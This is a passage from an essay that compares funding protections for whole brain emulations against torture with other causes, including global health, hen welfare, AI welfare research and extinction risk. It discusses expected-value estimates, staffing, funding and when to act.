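| Sends lawyers to detainees (invented figures) | $1,000 per hour of torture | How an emulation's hour compares with a person's |
| Funds GiveWell's top programmes | $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved | How many hours of torture are as bad as a child's death |
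| Frees hens from cages | $9 to $50 per hour of excruciating pain, with much milder pain averted as well | How much a hen's pain counts, and how much milder pain counts |

### Other speculative causes

Estimates for emulations are so loose that it may be fairer to compare them with similarly loose estimates, the closest being those for the welfare of AI systems. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one, assuming the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040. A billion people live through about 8.8 trillion hours a year. If a thousandth of the equivalent experience in digital minds were severe suffering, it would amount to about 8.8 billion hours a year, close to the larger total for emulations.

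AI systems therefore probably have more at stake, and sooner, but the case that emulations could suffer is stronger. 80,000 Hours uses emulations as its strongest case for sentience in computers, then argues that if a copied brain can feel, it would be surprising if only copies could. People who reject that step, perhaps because they accept only a brain's organisation as evidence of sentience, might care a lot about emulations and very little about chatbots.

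Preventing human extinction is harder to compare. Suppose $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, that saves an expected eight lives at $125,000 each, far more than GiveWell's programmes spend per life saved. If the same money lowers the risk by one in ten million, it saves an expected 800 lives at $1,250 each, which is less than GiveWell's programmes spend. If future generations also count, preventing extinction is worth far more than almost any other cause at either figure. As with emulations, the answer depends mostly on two numbers that nobody can measure.

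The two causes also affect each other. Emulations can be tortured only if humanity survives long enough to build them, so preventing extinction raises P(built). For people who expect the future to be mostly good, the causes are complementary, because protecting the future from torture is worth more when that future is more likely to happen. People who think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering may see survival itself as a risk, which would give them a reason to improve the future before working to make it more likely.

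### Rankings, money and staff

80,000 Hours, which publishes an influential ranking of causes, included whole brain emulation in 2020 among issues that might prove as pressing as its top priorities but that it had not investigated enough to know. EA Forum's *Whole brain emulation* records that 80,000 Hours still called emulation a "potential highest priority area" in 2022. 80,000 Hours' own undated profile, also titled *Whole brain emulation*, marks the subject as one the organization sometimes recommends.

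The reasons for this apparent support for the cause have little to do with torture. The profile mostly discusses whether emulation would be a safer route to powerful AI than other methods, and whether to speed up its development. It also mentions that emulations could lock in a totalitarian regime or create other risks of suffering, and adds at the end that creating artificial sentience would raise further problems.

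Victims are more central to the group's newer concern, digital minds in general. In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* listed the moral status of digital minds and risks of suffering on a vast scale as emerging priorities. An early 2026 version of its *Our list of the most pressing world problems* keeps digital minds among the emerging challenges, below loss of control over AI, the use of AI to seize power, and catastrophic pandemics.

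These rankings reflect the beliefs of one thoughtful group. The group says it draws on a modest amount of research and is fairly sure the order is wrong in places. It also decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AI, so its ranking would favour digital minds over prisoners or hens even if the group had learned nothing new about any of them.

Figures on staff and money are more concrete, though they come from different years.

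| Area | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Building emulations | Fewer than 500 | – |
| Moral status of digital minds (2024) | A few dozen | Little dedicated funding |
| AI alignment and control | About 1,000 | – |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | – | $1 billion to $2 billion a year |
| The Humane League (2024) | – | $24.4 million |
| Programmes that GiveWell funds (2025) | – | About $427 million |

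The figure for AI alignment and control comes from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. GiveWell's total is calculated from its *Metrics Report 2025*, which gives $303 million as 71% of the funds GiveWell directed. The figures for digital minds are probably too low now. In October 2024 researchers launched Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems, and Caviola and Saad report that the AI company Anthropic has since started a research programme on the welfare of its models.

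Hardly any of this work concerns the torture of emulations. The report that estimated how many people are building them explicitly excludes ethics and consciousness. 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working full-time even on the broader question of whether emulation deserves more attention. Because so few people work on this, one capable researcher might make a significant difference.

The small number of builders is also an opportunity. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that in such a small community, each person's presence or absence can shape the whole field. Good habits should have the same effect. Someone who wanted every emulation laboratory to log each run, or to guard its files in a certain way, would have to persuade a few hundred people and the handful of funders who pay them. They also recommend moving more of the work to startups and specialised research organisations, which may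 not have a university's ethics committees. Funders could write conditions into those organisations' first grants.

Neglect isn't always a sign of opportunity, because people also neglect problems that nobody can do anything about. After reviewing The Humane League's spending plans, Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that the charity could use $28.7 million a year effectively in 2026 and 2027. No organisation could draw up a comparable plan for emulations until someone found out which measures were likely to work.

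### Tiny chances of vast suffering

Some people think these comparisons don't matter, because the future could contain so much suffering that even a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs everything else. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin quote a suggestion that digital suffering could quickly exceed all the suffering of living things in the planet's history. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate, which it warns readers not to rely on, that there could be up to 10^58 human-like digital minds. If someone tortured one in every billion billion of them for an hour, there would be 10^40 hours of torture. A one in 10^30 chance of preventing it would then prevent ten billion hours of torture in expectation.

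The case for accepting this conclusion is stronger than it seems. People sensibly multiply the stakes by the probability when they decide about fire insurance and reactor safety, and it is hard to say how small a probability must be before they should stop. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and has a one in a thousand chance of success, and 10,000 people each consider giving $100. Each donor's share of the chance is one in ten million. If everyone ignored chances below one in a million, nobody would give, even if they all agreed that the campaign was worth funding. The donors could instead judge the campaign as a whole, but they would then need a rule for which donations to group together.

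The main problem is that nobody can estimate such chances. A person who says "one in 10^30" has no evidence against one in 10^35, which would make the cause 100,000 times less valuable. It is also uncertain whether the work would do more good than harm. A published list of the brain states that mark agony might help inspectors prevent it or help a sadist cause it. When both effects have a tiny probability and enormous stakes, the expected value depends on which probability is larger.

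High estimates based on weak evidence also tend to be too high. If someone rates a hundred projects by a method that is often wrong by a factor of 100, the top project is probably overrated. Its rating should be lowered before comparing it with a project that has a record of results.

Charity evaluators already make this kind of adjustment. A commenter on *Announcing ACE’s 2025 Charity Recommendations* noticed that Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) had recommended a Brazilian vegetarian society over Legal Impact for Chickens, a charity that hopes for transformative court victories, despite estimating that the legal charity would do 34 times as much good per dollar. ACE had explained that the victories had not happened yet and that it preferred charities with a record of large-scale results. It gave more weight to a better record than to a 34-fold gap, which is small compared with the gaps in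 speculative estimates for digital minds.

This objection defeats the argument from 10^40 hours but not a more ordinary one. The worked estimate assumes a 10% probability that emulations exist and can suffer, and that the money raises the chance of effective inspection by one percentage point. The money therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of making any difference, which is low but not unusual for a political campaign. The 80,000 Hours article gives the same figure as its upper limit for the chance that today's work on digital minds has good effects lasting thousands or millions of years. Someone who doesn't want enormous numbers to decide the question can cap the hours at stake at ten billion and still have a case to consider.

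### Acting now or waiting

80,000 Hours has given reasons to work early on rules for settling outer space, and these may also apply to protecting emulated minds, even if human emulation is a century away. Treaties and constitutions tend to persist once they exist. People may find it easier to agree on fair rules while nobody knows who will gain from them. New technology could also bring the problem forward, and proposals prepared in advance would have an advantage in the rush that followed.

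The second reason is the strongest for emulations. No company earns money from them today, so a rule restricting what owners may do would have few opponents. Factory farming shows what can happen without early rules. Producers adopted its methods one at a time because they were cheap, and nobody ever voted to keep billions of animals that way. By the time many people objected, an industry and its customers depended on those methods.

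Waiting also has advantages. A researcher in 2080 may know things that researchers today have to guess, such as which molecules matter, which hardware emulations run on and who owns it. Advanced AI may be better than people at answering the philosophical questions. There should also be some warning before human emulation, because, as 80,000 Hours notes, researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as the roundworm first. Finally, if $1 million is invested at a return of 5% a year above inflation, it becomes about $11.5 million in fifty years, so waiting is better if a dollar then does more than about a twelfth of the good it does now.

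But a fund has to survive and keep its purpose, and 80,000 Hours doubted that any existing financial vehicle could reliably do so for more than a century. The warning time may also be shorter than it appears if AI does most of the work on emulation, since an emulated human could then follow an emulated mouse within months instead of decades.

The early design of digital minds might not persist, because a society creating them in large numbers will probably be changing fast. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason to doubt that first choices will be critical. It thinks bad practices could still last if a stable totalitarian regime benefited from them, or if people feared loosening their control. The argument for acting early is therefore stronger for rules about who controls the hardware than for technical standards, which engineers will revise anyway.

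A funder could support some work now and leave the rest until later. Some work would be useful however the technology develops, such as a legal definition of cruelty that isn't limited to biological beings, or an agreement about what laboratories must do once someone has emulated a mouse. Detailed inspection rules for computers that don't exist yet can wait. A funder could also decide in advance which events would trigger more spending, for example a roundworm emulation that passes independent tests. That would avoid paying for fifty years of speculative work, but it relies on the funder still following the field when the event happens.

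### Whether work on AI welfare already covers emulations

There is a good case for donors who worry about emulations to simply support research on the welfare of AI systems. Caviola and Saad's definition of a digital mind includes brain simulations, and researchers in the field study how to tell whether a computer suffers, what the law should require if it might, and who should need a licence. A law against cruelty to sentient software would protect an emulation as much as a chatbot. If digital minds made by machine learning come first, as most of the survey's participants expected, people will have settled many of these questions by the time anyone emulates a human.

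Other parts of the problem don't carry over so well.

| Task | Would work on AI welfare cover it? |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether a computer can suffer | Mostly, though emulations allow a direct comparison with brains |
| Outlawing cruelty to sentient software | Yes, if legislators define it broadly |
| Designing systems that cannot suffer | No, because a faithful emulation inherits the capacity |
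| Stopping thieves from copying a person's file | Only in part, since AI companies protect their models for other reasons |
| Setting rules for brain-mapping laboratories | No |
| Finding torture on private computers | In part |

The two groups of researchers also worry about different wrongdoers. 80,000 Hours expects that digital minds would mostly suffer through accident or ignorance, although it mentions sadism as a possibility. An AI company that unknowingly harmed its models might change its methods if shown the evidence. Evidence might not stop someone who tortures a stolen copy of a former partner, because they already know the victim is begging and may be doing it for that reason.

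Concern for AI welfare could even make emulations harder to protect. If millions of people become convinced that their chatbots suffer, and researchers later establish that they don't, the public might dismiss an emulation's pleas too. More states might also try to stop chatbots from gaining rights by copying Ohio's bill declaring AI nonsentient. Someone in those debates would have to point out that a copied human brain is a different case, and people who focus on language models may not think of it.

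If other funders will pay for the general research anyway, another $1 million for theories of consciousness would add little for emulations. The money would go further on tasks that AI welfare work leaves out, such as securing brain scans and persuading the few laboratories that map brains to adopt rules. But those tasks might need only a few people until someone emulates a mammal. Much more work would need funding if the general research stalled or funders lost interest in AI welfare.
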